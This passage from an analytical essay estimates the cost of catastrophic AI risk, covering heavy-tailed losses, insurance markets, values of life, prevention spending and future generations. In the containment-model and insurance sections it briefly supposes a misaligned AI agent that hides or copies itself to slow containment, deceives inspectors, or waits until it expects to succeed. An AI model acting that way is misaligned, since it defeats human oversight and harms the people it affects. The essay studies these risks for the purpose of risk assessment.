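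The chance of ten years without a serious failure is e^(−0.2), or 82%, so an analyst with a decade of records would probably see only the small incidents and estimate the average annual loss at a third of its true value. The insurer also needs to hold far more in reserve than the average annual loss, because the serious failures alone give the annual loss a standard deviation of about $2.8 billion.

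### What a heavy tail does to the average

In that example every serious failure cost the same. Real losses vary, and for some kinds the largest are so big that no typical size exists. The standard model for such losses is a power law, in which the chance that a loss L exceeds x is:

P(L > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare. A lower α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1). In the table, m is $1 million.

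| Exponent | Average loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 trillion | Share of the average from losses above $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 1 in 4 million | 25% |
| 0.8, no loss above $487 trillion | $215 million | 1 in 63,000 | 72% |

Without a cap, an exponent of 0.8 gives an infinite average loss. Each individual loss is finite, but the average of a growing record never settles, because losses large enough to pull it up again keep occurring. The cap of $487 trillion is the figure for world wealth that Stix and colleagues used to price extinction. The average is $215 million if larger losses are ruled out, and $269 million if each of them is counted as a loss of exactly $487 trillion. The second figure is a quarter higher, even though only one loss in nine million would reach the cap.

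A finite average can also be unrealistic. With an exponent of 1.1 and no cap on losses, about 14% of the $11 million average comes from losses larger than the world's total wealth.

The exponent α is hard to measure. With n losses, its standard error is roughly α/√n. Johansmeyer's list of cyber catastrophes has 24 events. If a power law fitted to that many losses gave an exponent of 1.1, the 95% interval would run from about 0.66 to 1.54. With a smallest loss of $1 million, the average loss could be anything from just under $3 million to infinity.

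### Weitzman's theorem and Nordhaus's reply

One argument for a very large estimate starts from this uncertainty. If nobody can rule out a heavy tail, and a heavy tail would dominate the average, then the worst outcomes should dominate the decision even though none has occurred. The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known version of this argument in a 2009 paper on climate change and called his result the dismal theorem.

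Weitzman assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero. He also pointed out that analysts know the spread of possible outcomes only from limited evidence. Even if the outcomes follow a bell curve, uncertainty about its width produces a distribution with much fatter tails. From these two points, he found that society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little more consumption in the worst futures.

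A simplified calculation shows how the expected value of an extra dollar can be infinite. Suppose a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, so that it is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, 10,000 times as much at a hundredth and a million times as much at a thousandth. Suppose also that the chances of these falls are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Multiplying each value by its chance gives 0.1, 1 and 10. If the pattern continues, each deeper fall adds ten times as much as the one before, so the sum has no limit. If the chances instead shrank a thousandfold at each step, each fall would add a tenth as much as the one before, and the sum would be finite.

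A real decision needs a finite number, so Weitzman limited how bad the worst outcome could be, using something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The answer then depends largely on this limit. In the simplified calculation, the total is 1.1 if consumption can fall no lower than a hundredth of today's level, and 11.1 if it can fall to a thousandth.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if people are extremely averse to risk, the tail is very fat, and society can't learn about the danger and act in time. Such extreme risk aversion is hard to defend as an assumption, since it implies that people would give up almost everything to remove a vanishingly small chance of ruin, which they don't do in practice.

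Nordhaus refutes the claim that uncertainty alone justifies an unlimited estimate, but he doesn't show that the tail for AI is thin. His argument also depends on whether people can learn and act in time. Soares and Carlsmith disagree about this for AI, since Soares expects almost no interval between harmless systems and unstoppable ones. Anyone who applies Weitzman's theorem to AI therefore still has to argue that people would respond too late.

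### Writing the disasters before pricing them

Fitting a curve to past losses assumes that analysts know what kinds of loss are possible, but Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts do not know this for advanced AI. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that "God alone knows". They propose writing detailed scenarios to steadily move events from the third group into the second, and having insurance underwriters price each scenario.

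Their template is an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. One year it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The scenario specified the explosive, the wind and the area of contamination. No such attack had ever happened, but the insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered in the area.

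For AI, an agency would write a scenario and send it to a community of underwriters. They would estimate its annual rate λ and average loss ξ. The agency would add λ × ξ to the running total for observed and imagined events, publish the result and start again. An analyst who skips this work and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk will be off by:

bias = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

A scenario with a 1% annual rate and an average loss of $500 billion adds $5 billion to the expected annual loss. An analyst with a π of 0.2 would miss $4 billion of that.

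The formula measures the gap from the underwriters' estimate, which could itself be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but mostly assume that these errors average out to zero. That is plausible for a bomb in a city full of insured buildings, but much less so for an AI takeover, where underwriters would have no similar claims to learn from and might all be wrong in the same way.

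The paper considers the possibility that fear inflates the estimates. Its main safeguard is to keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters, who can then read a terrifying story sceptically and give it a rate close to zero. The paper also warns against assigning an infinite or massive loss to one imagined event, because that event could then outweigh every benefit of AI. Its model rules out the infinite case by assuming that the average loss is finite. This assumption is reasonable for an insurer, but it means that the procedure can't settle the dispute between Weitzman and Nordhaus.

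The paper illustrates its method with the Atlanta bomb and a nerve-agent attack on the New York subway that a terrorist plans with AI. In both cases people choose the target. The paper acknowledges that a misaligned system could respond to the exercise itself by preferring harmful actions that nobody has imagined or prepared for. It suggests keeping some scenarios secret, which would make it harder for analysts to share and check them.

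### From test scores to annual damage

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, have gone further towards actual numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method:

1. Choose representative scenarios from the possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
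3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose evidence about what AI systems can do, mainly scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each level of ability would change the quantities.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a distribution of annual harm.

The method was developed on cyberattacks that people carry out with AI's help. It estimates annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. With invented numbers, 50 groups making 20 attempts each, with a 2% success rate and $5 million of damage per success, would cause $100 million of damage a year. If AI raised these to 60 groups, 40 attempts each and a 3% success rate, the damage would be $360 million. The total more than triples, although no single factor more than doubles. Defenders can use the breakdown to see which factor matters most.

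The researchers link test scores to the factors by asking experts to imagine a model that can solve tasks only up to a certain difficulty. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a given piece of malware. They give a best guess with a range, discuss their answers and revise them. The simulation draws thousands of values from these ranges and can produce results such as a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in annual damage.

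Murray and colleagues tested their review process by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm from AI is too scarce to validate such models properly. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) faces the same difficulty. It defines AI risk as expected loss, but its monitor infers risk from a system's behaviour because it cannot observe the losses or their probabilities directly.

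The method is meant to cover loss of control as well, but it fits power-seeking poorly because it estimates how much AI adds to a risk that already exists. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no such baseline. Without AI, there would be no attacks by misaligned AI systems, so a percentage increase would not give a useful figure. Experts would have to estimate the whole risk directly.

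The other difficulty is that the researchers avoid steps whose outcome would change the attacker's path, because branching complicates the model. A criminal who fails may give up or move on to an easier victim, but an agent with a fixed goal could try another route to the same target. If each of ten independent routes has a 2% chance of success, an agent that tries them all has about an 18% chance of succeeding, so a model of only one route would understate the risk about ninefold.

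### What insurers cover

Insurers put their own money behind their estimates, so their behaviour could in principle reveal how large they think the tail is. The fullest account of that behaviour is *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which argues that insurers could cover AI agents for billions of dollars per company by 2030. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. His co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim. Several of these firms would gain business from a larger market for AI insurance, and a government guarantee would relieve insurers and AI companies of the worst losses.

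According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was "silent", meaning that it sat in cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. Insurers have been closing this gap by excluding AI. Since January 2026, new standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings.

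A few specialist insurers now sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million, but many insurers refuse to cover a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. Three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

These exclusions are weak evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe, because an insurer that can't price a risk has reason to exclude it whether it is large or small. Premiums are little more informative, because a policy limit caps the payout, so the premium doesn't depend on how far losses exceed the limit. For the three power laws in the table, a policy that pays at most $50 million per loss has an average payout of $2.7 million with an exponent of 1.5, $4.2 million with 1.1 and $6.9 million with 0.8. The average loss goes from $3 million to infinity across these cases,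 while the average payout grows only by a factor of about 2.5.

Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is getting heavier. They estimate that incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80% over the period. But they argue that the worst incidents became more serious over the same period. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Families were also suing AI companies over deaths.

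They call their incident data too noisy for strong conclusions, and there is even less evidence on severity. The few lawsuits are a poor sample, and their claims are not yet proven losses. The largest recorded loss also tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the tail of the distribution stays the same. For a power law, the largest of n losses grows roughly as n^(1/α), so with α = 1.5, four times as many incidents would make the largest loss about 2.5 times as large. The increase from a refund to a lost contract is far bigger than that, but these cases were not selected as the largest losses of their years.

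If the tail became heavy enough, selling more policies would no longer make an insurer safer. Good and bad luck normally cancel out across many customers. But if losses had a tail exponent of 0.8 and no cap, selling a hundred times as many policies would roughly triple the typical average loss per policy, because a larger portfolio is more likely to include a ruinous claim.

Insurers plan for such claims by modelling specific disasters. Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have published cyberattack scenarios with loss estimates. Trout and colleagues call for similar work on AI, including estimates of the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years, and say much of it has yet to begin. A British parliamentary committee has also asked for AI scenarios of this kind.

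Their own largest figure is several trillion dollars of lost US output over five years, which they warn could follow a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage as insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped using AI and investors fled. Losses could therefore reach trillions of dollars without any takeover, but their main precedent is much milder. They put the total cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, less than three times the $56 billion for lives and property. Their AI scenario needs total losses at least twenty times the direct damage. AI may come to matter more to the economy than aviation and construction did in 2001, but showing that would require a model of the economy.

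### Who would pay for the rest

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope with catastrophes of up to about $50 billion. They expect almost no private cover for larger catastrophes, in which they include loss of control. The $50 billion limit is about a twentieth of Carlsmith's $1 trillion threshold.

There are several proposals for insuring more of the potential losses. AI companies could form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own, as American nuclear operators have done. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Investors must set aside the full sum at risk, which makes these bonds expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

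The largest losses would fall to the state. Under the American system for nuclear accidents, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. A similar arrangement for AI could keep insurers in the market and let the government demand safety measures in return. But it could also give AI companies less reason to prevent the worst losses, because they would expect the public to bear them. Trout and colleagues note evidence of this effect in the American terrorism insurance scheme, which they describe as a straight subsidy.

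Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to make AI companies pay for catastrophic risks before a disaster happens. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, so he would have courts award punitive damages after smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose it also carries a 10% chance of a near miss that reaches court. A $10 billion award for the near miss would make the developer's expected payment equal to the expected loss.

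The punitive damages proposal targets the losses that insurance leaves out, but it requires a court to know the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were one in a million, the right award would be $100 million. Other scholars would limit or bar punitive damages because insurers find them hard to price. Both sides still have to estimate the tail. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction.

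### Can ordinary incidents reveal the tail?

The history of nuclear insurance suggests that insurers can price rare disasters without many past cases to study. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers rated nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy, helped by engineers who inspected the plants. Unlike a reactor, however, a misaligned AI might change its behaviour to deceive inspectors. Whether the same approach could work for such an AI depends on what produces the tail of the loss distribution.

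One simple mechanism links the power law to the earlier model of growth and containment. Suppose a loss starts at $1 million and grows at a continuous rate g per day until people stop it, and that they stop it at a constant rate h per day. The loss exceeds x only if the incident lasts longer than ln(x/m)/g days. The probability of that is:

P(L > x) = e^(−h × ln(x/m)/g) = (m/x)^(h/g)

This is a power law with exponent h/g. The tail is heavy when people are slow to stop a loss compared with how fast it grows.

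If losses grow by 10% a day and people stop them at a rate of 15% a day, the exponent is 1.5 and the average loss is $3 million. If a strategic agent cuts the stopping rate to 8% by hiding or keeping copies of itself, the exponent falls to 0.8 and the average loss rises to $215 million, even if no loss can exceed world wealth. The average time people need to stop the agent less than doubles, from about seven days to twelve and a half, but the average loss grows roughly seventyfold.

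A tail fitted to ordinary incidents therefore describes how well people contain failures that don't resist them. It could be accurate for chatbot errors and software faults but far too thin for an agent that works against containment. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. The tail could also be too heavy, since defenders might stop an obvious attack faster than an unnoticed fault, and real losses stop growing when an agent runs out of computers or money to take.

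Estimating frequency raises a similar problem. The compound Poisson model assumes that losses arrive at a constant rate, so each year without a loss lowers an analyst's estimate of that rate. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that random arrival may be a fair approximation even for a scheming system, because such a system would avoid becoming predictable. The approximation works for a system that acts from time to time, but not for one that waits until it expects to succeed.

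The incidents of 2026 are still useful for this purpose, more for their timing than their costs. Records of how fast agents gained access, how long people took to notice and whether the agents got back in afterwards are direct evidence about g and h. Investigators have published some of these times for the attack on Hugging Face. An insurer could start collecting such records now, before it has enough large claims to fit any curve.

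## The value of lives and wealth that exist today

Better incident records could help an insurer estimate how fast losses grow, but not how much people lose when they are permanently disempowered. The most cautious way to value that loss is to count only people alive today and what they own. Even then, the standard methods give totals that differ by a factor of more than 160, and all of them value the loss from extinction rather than disempowerment.

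### What the world owns

Stix and colleagues took their $487 trillion figure for world wealth from the Swiss bank UBS, reasoning that all of it would be lost if humanity died out. UBS adds up people's financial assets and property and subtracts their debts. The total varies a good deal from year to year. Börsen-Zeitung's *UBS Global Wealth Report* gives about $470 trillion for 2024, and the wealth bands in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* add up to about $518 trillion for the end of 2025. The newer figure covers 56 markets that hold over 92% of the world's wealth, so the full total could be as high as $563 trillion. Part of the increase came from a weaker dollar, which raised the dollar value of wealth elsewhere, so this estimate of the loss from extinction depends partly on exchange rates.

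Wealth is also a poor proxy for lives. According to UBS, 1.62 billion adults have less than $10,000 each and together hold about $3.2 trillion, or 0.6% of the total, while the 58 million adults with at least $1 million hold 48%. If a catastrophe killed everyone in the poorer group and destroyed everything they owned, the loss measured in wealth would be less than a quarter of the $14.4 trillion that Stix and colleagues used for Covid-19.

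### Posner's $600 trillion

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, put a value on the people instead. His 2004 book *Catastrophe* estimated the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. A hostile review in Mises Daily treated this figure as an unintended argument against putting a price on such things at all. Posner concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. According to *The Big One*, a review of the book (Parson 2007), he set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance.

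According to Stix and colleagues, Posner valued each life at $50,000. At that value, his $600 trillion total represents 12 billion lives, but only about 6 billion people were alive when he wrote, and they account for $300 trillion. The other $300 trillion must cover something else, such as population growth, people not yet born or an allowance for suffering. Stix and colleagues reuse the total without explaining what the other half covers. Valuing the 8 billion people alive today at $50,000 each gives $400 trillion, which would lower Stix and colleagues' average price for extinction from $543.5 trillion to $443.5 trillion.

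Posner could have chosen a much higher value, since the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy had put the median value of a statistical life for prime-aged American workers at about $7 million. The Harvard Crimson gives two reasons why he did not multiply this figure by the world's population. Workers in poor countries may have to accept greater dangers for extra pay, so the same method produces a much lower value there. People also value their lives less as the risk of death becomes more remote. At $50,000 a life, someone would pay 50 cents to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. At the $10 million a life that US agencies now use, they would pay $100.

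The point about remoteness makes sense for an asteroid large enough to kill most or all people, which strikes once every 50 to 100 million years. It is a poor reason to use a low value for AI if the danger is as likely as Carlsmith thinks (5.4% by 2070).

Posner also used very different values for different disasters. Reason reported that, in a talk about the book, he valued the lives lost in a plague that kills 100 million Americans at $7 million each and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. By his own figures, losing 100 million Americans would be worse than losing everyone. Parson agreed with Posner that these dangers deserve more attention but thought he had developed his cost-benefit framework thinly and applied it unevenly.

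### Eight billion lives at $10 million

US government agencies routinely value an average American life at $10 million or more when they judge safety rules (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At $10 million each, the lives of the world's 8 billion people would be worth $80,000 trillion, or about 700 years of world output at its present level.

Economists have good reasons to distrust this multiplication. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh stresses that a value taken from small risks is not a market price for a particular life. Someone who pays $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk can usually find the money. At the same rate, that person would pay $540,000, more than six times annual output per American, to remove a 5.4% risk, and $10 million to avoid certain death.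 Hardly anyone could pay these amounts. Humanity as a whole could pay no more than the world's wealth plus whatever it could spare from future income.

The $80,000 trillion estimate could also be too low. Most people would probably not accept certain death for any sum of money. People's spending on their own safety is also weak evidence of how much they would mind the death of everyone they know.

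Another problem is that the $10 million value of a life is an American figure. World output per person is about $13,900, roughly a sixth of the American $85,000. If the value of a life falls in proportion to income, the world average is about $1.6 million and the total is about $13,000 trillion. The Harvard Crimson remarks that many people would find it repugnant to value poorer people's lives less. Using $10 million for everyone avoids this, but the total then doesn't reflect what the world's people would pay.

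| Measure | Total | Per person alive today |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 a life, 8 billion people | $400 trillion | $50,000 |
| World wealth | $487 trillion | $61,000 |
| Posner's cost of extinction | $600 trillion | $75,000 |
| $10 million a life, adjusted for income | $13,000 trillion | $1.6 million |
| $10 million a life for everyone | $80,000 trillion | $10 million |

The wealth figure is close to Posner's only by coincidence, since the first is the value of property and the second is the value of lives at a price he could have set far higher. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs a measure that accounts for what people can afford. The $80,000 trillion figure is better read as an ethical position that every death in the world should count as much as a death on an American road.

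### How much prevention is worth

The economist Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life to estimate how much of their income people would give up to reduce the risk of extinction from AI if they cared only about themselves.

In Jones's model, a representative person divides income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of a period, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ, or the danger passes for good. The person chooses x to maximise:

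u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the life that follows if the person survives, and β reduces that value because it comes later. Spending on safety lowers c but also lowers the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending would remove a share φ of it, and α sets how quickly spending does so.

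Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years, at most half of which spending can remove. Spending a full year's GDP on safety would remove half of that removable part. The baseline values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average American consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. The argument depends mainly on the value of life. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person.

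| Assumption | Justified spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he varied the risk between 0% and 2% and drew the other main inputs from wide ranges. Justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, though he adds that there is little sense this was the right amount.

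The percentages in the March 2025 version of the paper look much too high, however. Jones appears to count ten years of spending when he works out how far the risk falls, but only one year of its cost. In his baseline, the spending cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person.

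If the model includes the cost of all ten years and nothing else changes, justified spending in the baseline falls to zero and stays there until the initial risk passes about 2.4%. This makes the conclusion much more sensitive to the inputs, but large spending can still be worthwhile. With Carlsmith's 5.4% as the initial risk, the corrected model justifies spending about 9% of GDP a year, although his figure is for disempowerment by 2070 and Jones's is for death within a decade. Even at a 1% risk, spending about 1.4% of GDP would be justified if spending a year's GDP removed 90% of the removable risk instead of half.

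Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that prevention is very valuable. They calculate that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even at the low probabilities they associate with Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about AI risk. They compare a risky future with one in which safety is certain, so the 10% measures what complete safety would be worth and doesn't show whether it could be achieved at that cost. Their calculation also has an infinite time horizon, so it isn't limited to people alive today.

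All these models consider one danger at a time. The American Economic Association's *The strange economics of global disasters* (2015) explains that deciding which catastrophes to avert is not straightforward when society faces several possible ones. If ten separate dangers each seemed to justify spending 9% of GDP, preventing them all would leave people with 10% of GDP to live on. Jones expects other existential risks to be too small to make much difference to his results.

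Counting only people alive today can also favour taking the risk. In an earlier paper, Jones considered AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. Suppose someone with 40 years left could expect 80 if AI went well. If only the expected number of years mattered, that person would accept any risk of immediate death below 50%.

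### Comfortable but powerless

People in Jones's model either die or carry on as before, so surviving without control costs nothing. The Australian Treasury lecture presents a standard formula for society's welfare that has the same gap:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

W is people's total satisfaction from consumption over time, with later years discounted at the rate ρ, and E is the average over possible futures. S is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. In a world where AI systems make every decision and keep people rich, S stays at 1 and consumption is high, so that world scores higher than the present one. Leigh says that a catastrophe could belong in the same category as extinction if humanity could never recover from it, but his formula has no term for lost control.

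Such a world could arrive without a disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. As AI replaces people in these systems, human influence could shrink gradually while output keeps rising. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, so some of the loss they describe would not count as harm from power-seeking.

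Measuring people's income instead of total output would reveal some of the harm. Suppose output triples from $111 trillion to $334 trillion, but the share that reaches people falls from 100% to 20% because AI systems use the rest for their own projects. People would then have $67 trillion to live on, 40% less than before. But if half the output still reached them, they would have $167 trillion, and this measure would also show a gain.

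Economists could try to value control directly by asking people what they would pay to protect it. To use an invented price, if people would pay $1 to cut the risk of comfortable disempowerment by one in 100,000, the implied value would be $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for 8 billion people. A real survey would have to ask about a condition nobody has experienced, and multiplying the answers by the world's population would raise the same doubts as it does for deaths.

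Stix and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure severity by giving each affected person a score between 0 and 1 for the damage to their health. A similar score could represent lost control:

loss = N × v × d

The loss is N × v × d, where N is the number of people, v is the value of a life and d is the share of that value that disappears when people lose control. If d is 10%, the loss is $40 trillion when a life is valued at $50,000 and $8,000 trillion when it is valued at $10 million. People who value self-government for its own sake would choose a high d, while those who value it only as a means to a good life might choose zero if that life were guaranteed.

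People without power could not enforce that guarantee. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the systems stop supporting people and everyone dies. The chance of this happening within 40 years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. That risk alone would make comfortable disempowerment up to a third as bad as immediate extinction for people alive today, whatever value is placed on a life. If the annual chance were 0.1%, the 40-year chance would be about 4%.

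The right number depends on what the systems would gain from keeping people alive and well. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work such as Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to help them. The criticism is fair because those incentives could change both d and the probability of extinction.

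### Putting probabilities and values together

Carlsmith's credences give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070 and an 8.1% chance of trillion-dollar damage without it. Using the $543.5 trillion price of extinction for disempowerment and $1 trillion for the lesser failures, the expected loss is:

(0.054 × $543.5 trillion) + (0.081 × $1 trillion) = $29.4 trillion

Disempowerment accounts for about $29.3 trillion of this, or over 99%, and the lesser failures for about $0.08 trillion. Carlsmith did not supply the value placed on disempowerment, and choosing a different one changes the total enormously.

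| Value placed on disempowerment | Total expected loss | Share from disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion: only the damage that precedes it | $0.14 trillion | 40% |
| $40 trillion: a tenth of each life at $50,000 | $2.2 trillion | 96% |
| $543.5 trillion: the price of extinction used by Stix and colleagues | $29.4 trillion | 99.7% |
| $8,000 trillion: a tenth of each life at $10 million | $432 trillion | 99.98% |
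| $80,000 trillion: each life at $10 million | $4,320 trillion | More than 99.99% |

The lowest value is $1 trillion because, in Carlsmith's argument, disempowerment comes after at least that much damage. The expected loss grows about 32,000-fold from the first row to the last, although the probabilities stay the same. Disempowerment makes up more than half the total once its value exceeds $1.5 trillion, which is less than $200 per person alive.

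Lower probabilities reduce the total expected loss but have much less effect on disempowerment's share of it. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave answers that imply a 0.5% chance of disempowerment and about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage without disempowerment. If disempowerment is counted as a $543.5 trillion loss, their expected loss is about $2.8 trillion, a tenth of the figure from Carlsmith's credences. Disempowerment still accounts for about 96% of it.

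Assigning a higher cost to the lesser failures also makes little difference to the total. If each cost $16 trillion, the estimate Carlsmith cites for Covid-19 in the United States, they would add $1.3 trillion to the expected loss instead of $0.08 trillion. With Carlsmith's probabilities and the $543.5 trillion cost, disempowerment would again account for about 96% of the total. More accurate costs for blackouts, thefts and pandemics would still help a government plan for those events.

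## Counting future generations

The largest estimates by far count future generations as well as people alive today. They rest on the argument that the future could hold a vast number of lives and that permanent human disempowerment would forfeit their value, so even a small probability of it carries an enormous expected loss.

### How many lives

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would destroy all the history that might have followed. He expected most people to disagree.

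Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), estimated how many lives that history could contain:

| Future | Main assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Humans on Earth | At least a billion people at a time, for at least a billion years | 10¹⁶ lives |
| Humans throughout the reachable universe | Current estimates of how much of the universe people could reach | 10³⁴ years of life |
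| Minds running on computers | Most future minds are simulations of human brains | 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives |

He treats all three as lower bounds. The smallest is already more than a million times the number of people alive today.

These numbers measure a loss only if unborn people count morally. Bostrom assumes that a life usually has positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. Some philosophers reject the last assumption. They think it is good to make people happy but neither good nor bad to create happy people, so on their view 10¹⁶ unborn lives add nothing to the loss. Bostrom doesn't try to settle this dispute and presents his assumptions as a simple version of one important family of moral theories.

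Carlsmith's original credences give a 5.1% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. If that catastrophe meant the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, the expected loss would be 510 trillion lives. At Posner's $50,000 a life, that is about $25 million trillion, nearly 900,000 times the $29.4 trillion figure, which prices disempowerment as if it were the extinction of people alive today. Nobody could pay that sum, so it is clearer to count lives from here on.

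Bostrom uses these numbers to argue for prevention. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save, on average, 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or 100 million. For minds on computers, he gives the estimate of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance of being right and supposes the risk falls by just 10⁻²⁰. He puts the benefit at 10²⁰ lives, but his inputs multiply to 10³⁰. Either number would support his argument. He concludes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

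### A future that may not last

Multiplying a tiny reduction in risk by 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity would otherwise survive long enough to live them. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad tests this assumption with a model that he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human life is worth v. Every century also carries the same risk r of extinction, after which there is no more value. The expected value of the future is then:

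V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth 4v if r is 20%, roughly what several well-known pessimists estimate for this century, and 999v if r is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore:

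(f × r) × (v/r) = fv

The gain from a given proportional cut in risk does not depend on the level of risk. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. Survival becomes two percentage points more likely and is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. With r at 2%, the same proportional cut makes survival only 0.2 percentage points more likely, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is still 0.1v. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain no more than v.

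If ten billion people live in each century, 0.1v is still a billion lives. Thorstad accepts that prevention may be very valuable, but he disputes the claim that its value is astronomical. He argues that this claim is hardest to defend for people who think the risk is very high, because they should also expect humanity's future to be short.

In the same model, if an AI takeover ended human history this century, the loss would be v/r, or 50 billion lives if r is 20% and each century has ten billion lives. At Carlsmith's probability of 5.1%, the expected loss is about 2.6 billion lives, 200,000 times smaller than the figure from Bostrom's lowest estimate.

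Thorstad then makes the model more generous. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in risk under several assumptions:

| Assumption | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Every century is worth v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| The cut applies to every future century | 0.56v | 56v |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5v | 50v |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5v | 49,950v |
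| Value grows with the cube of time | 60.5v | 75 million v |

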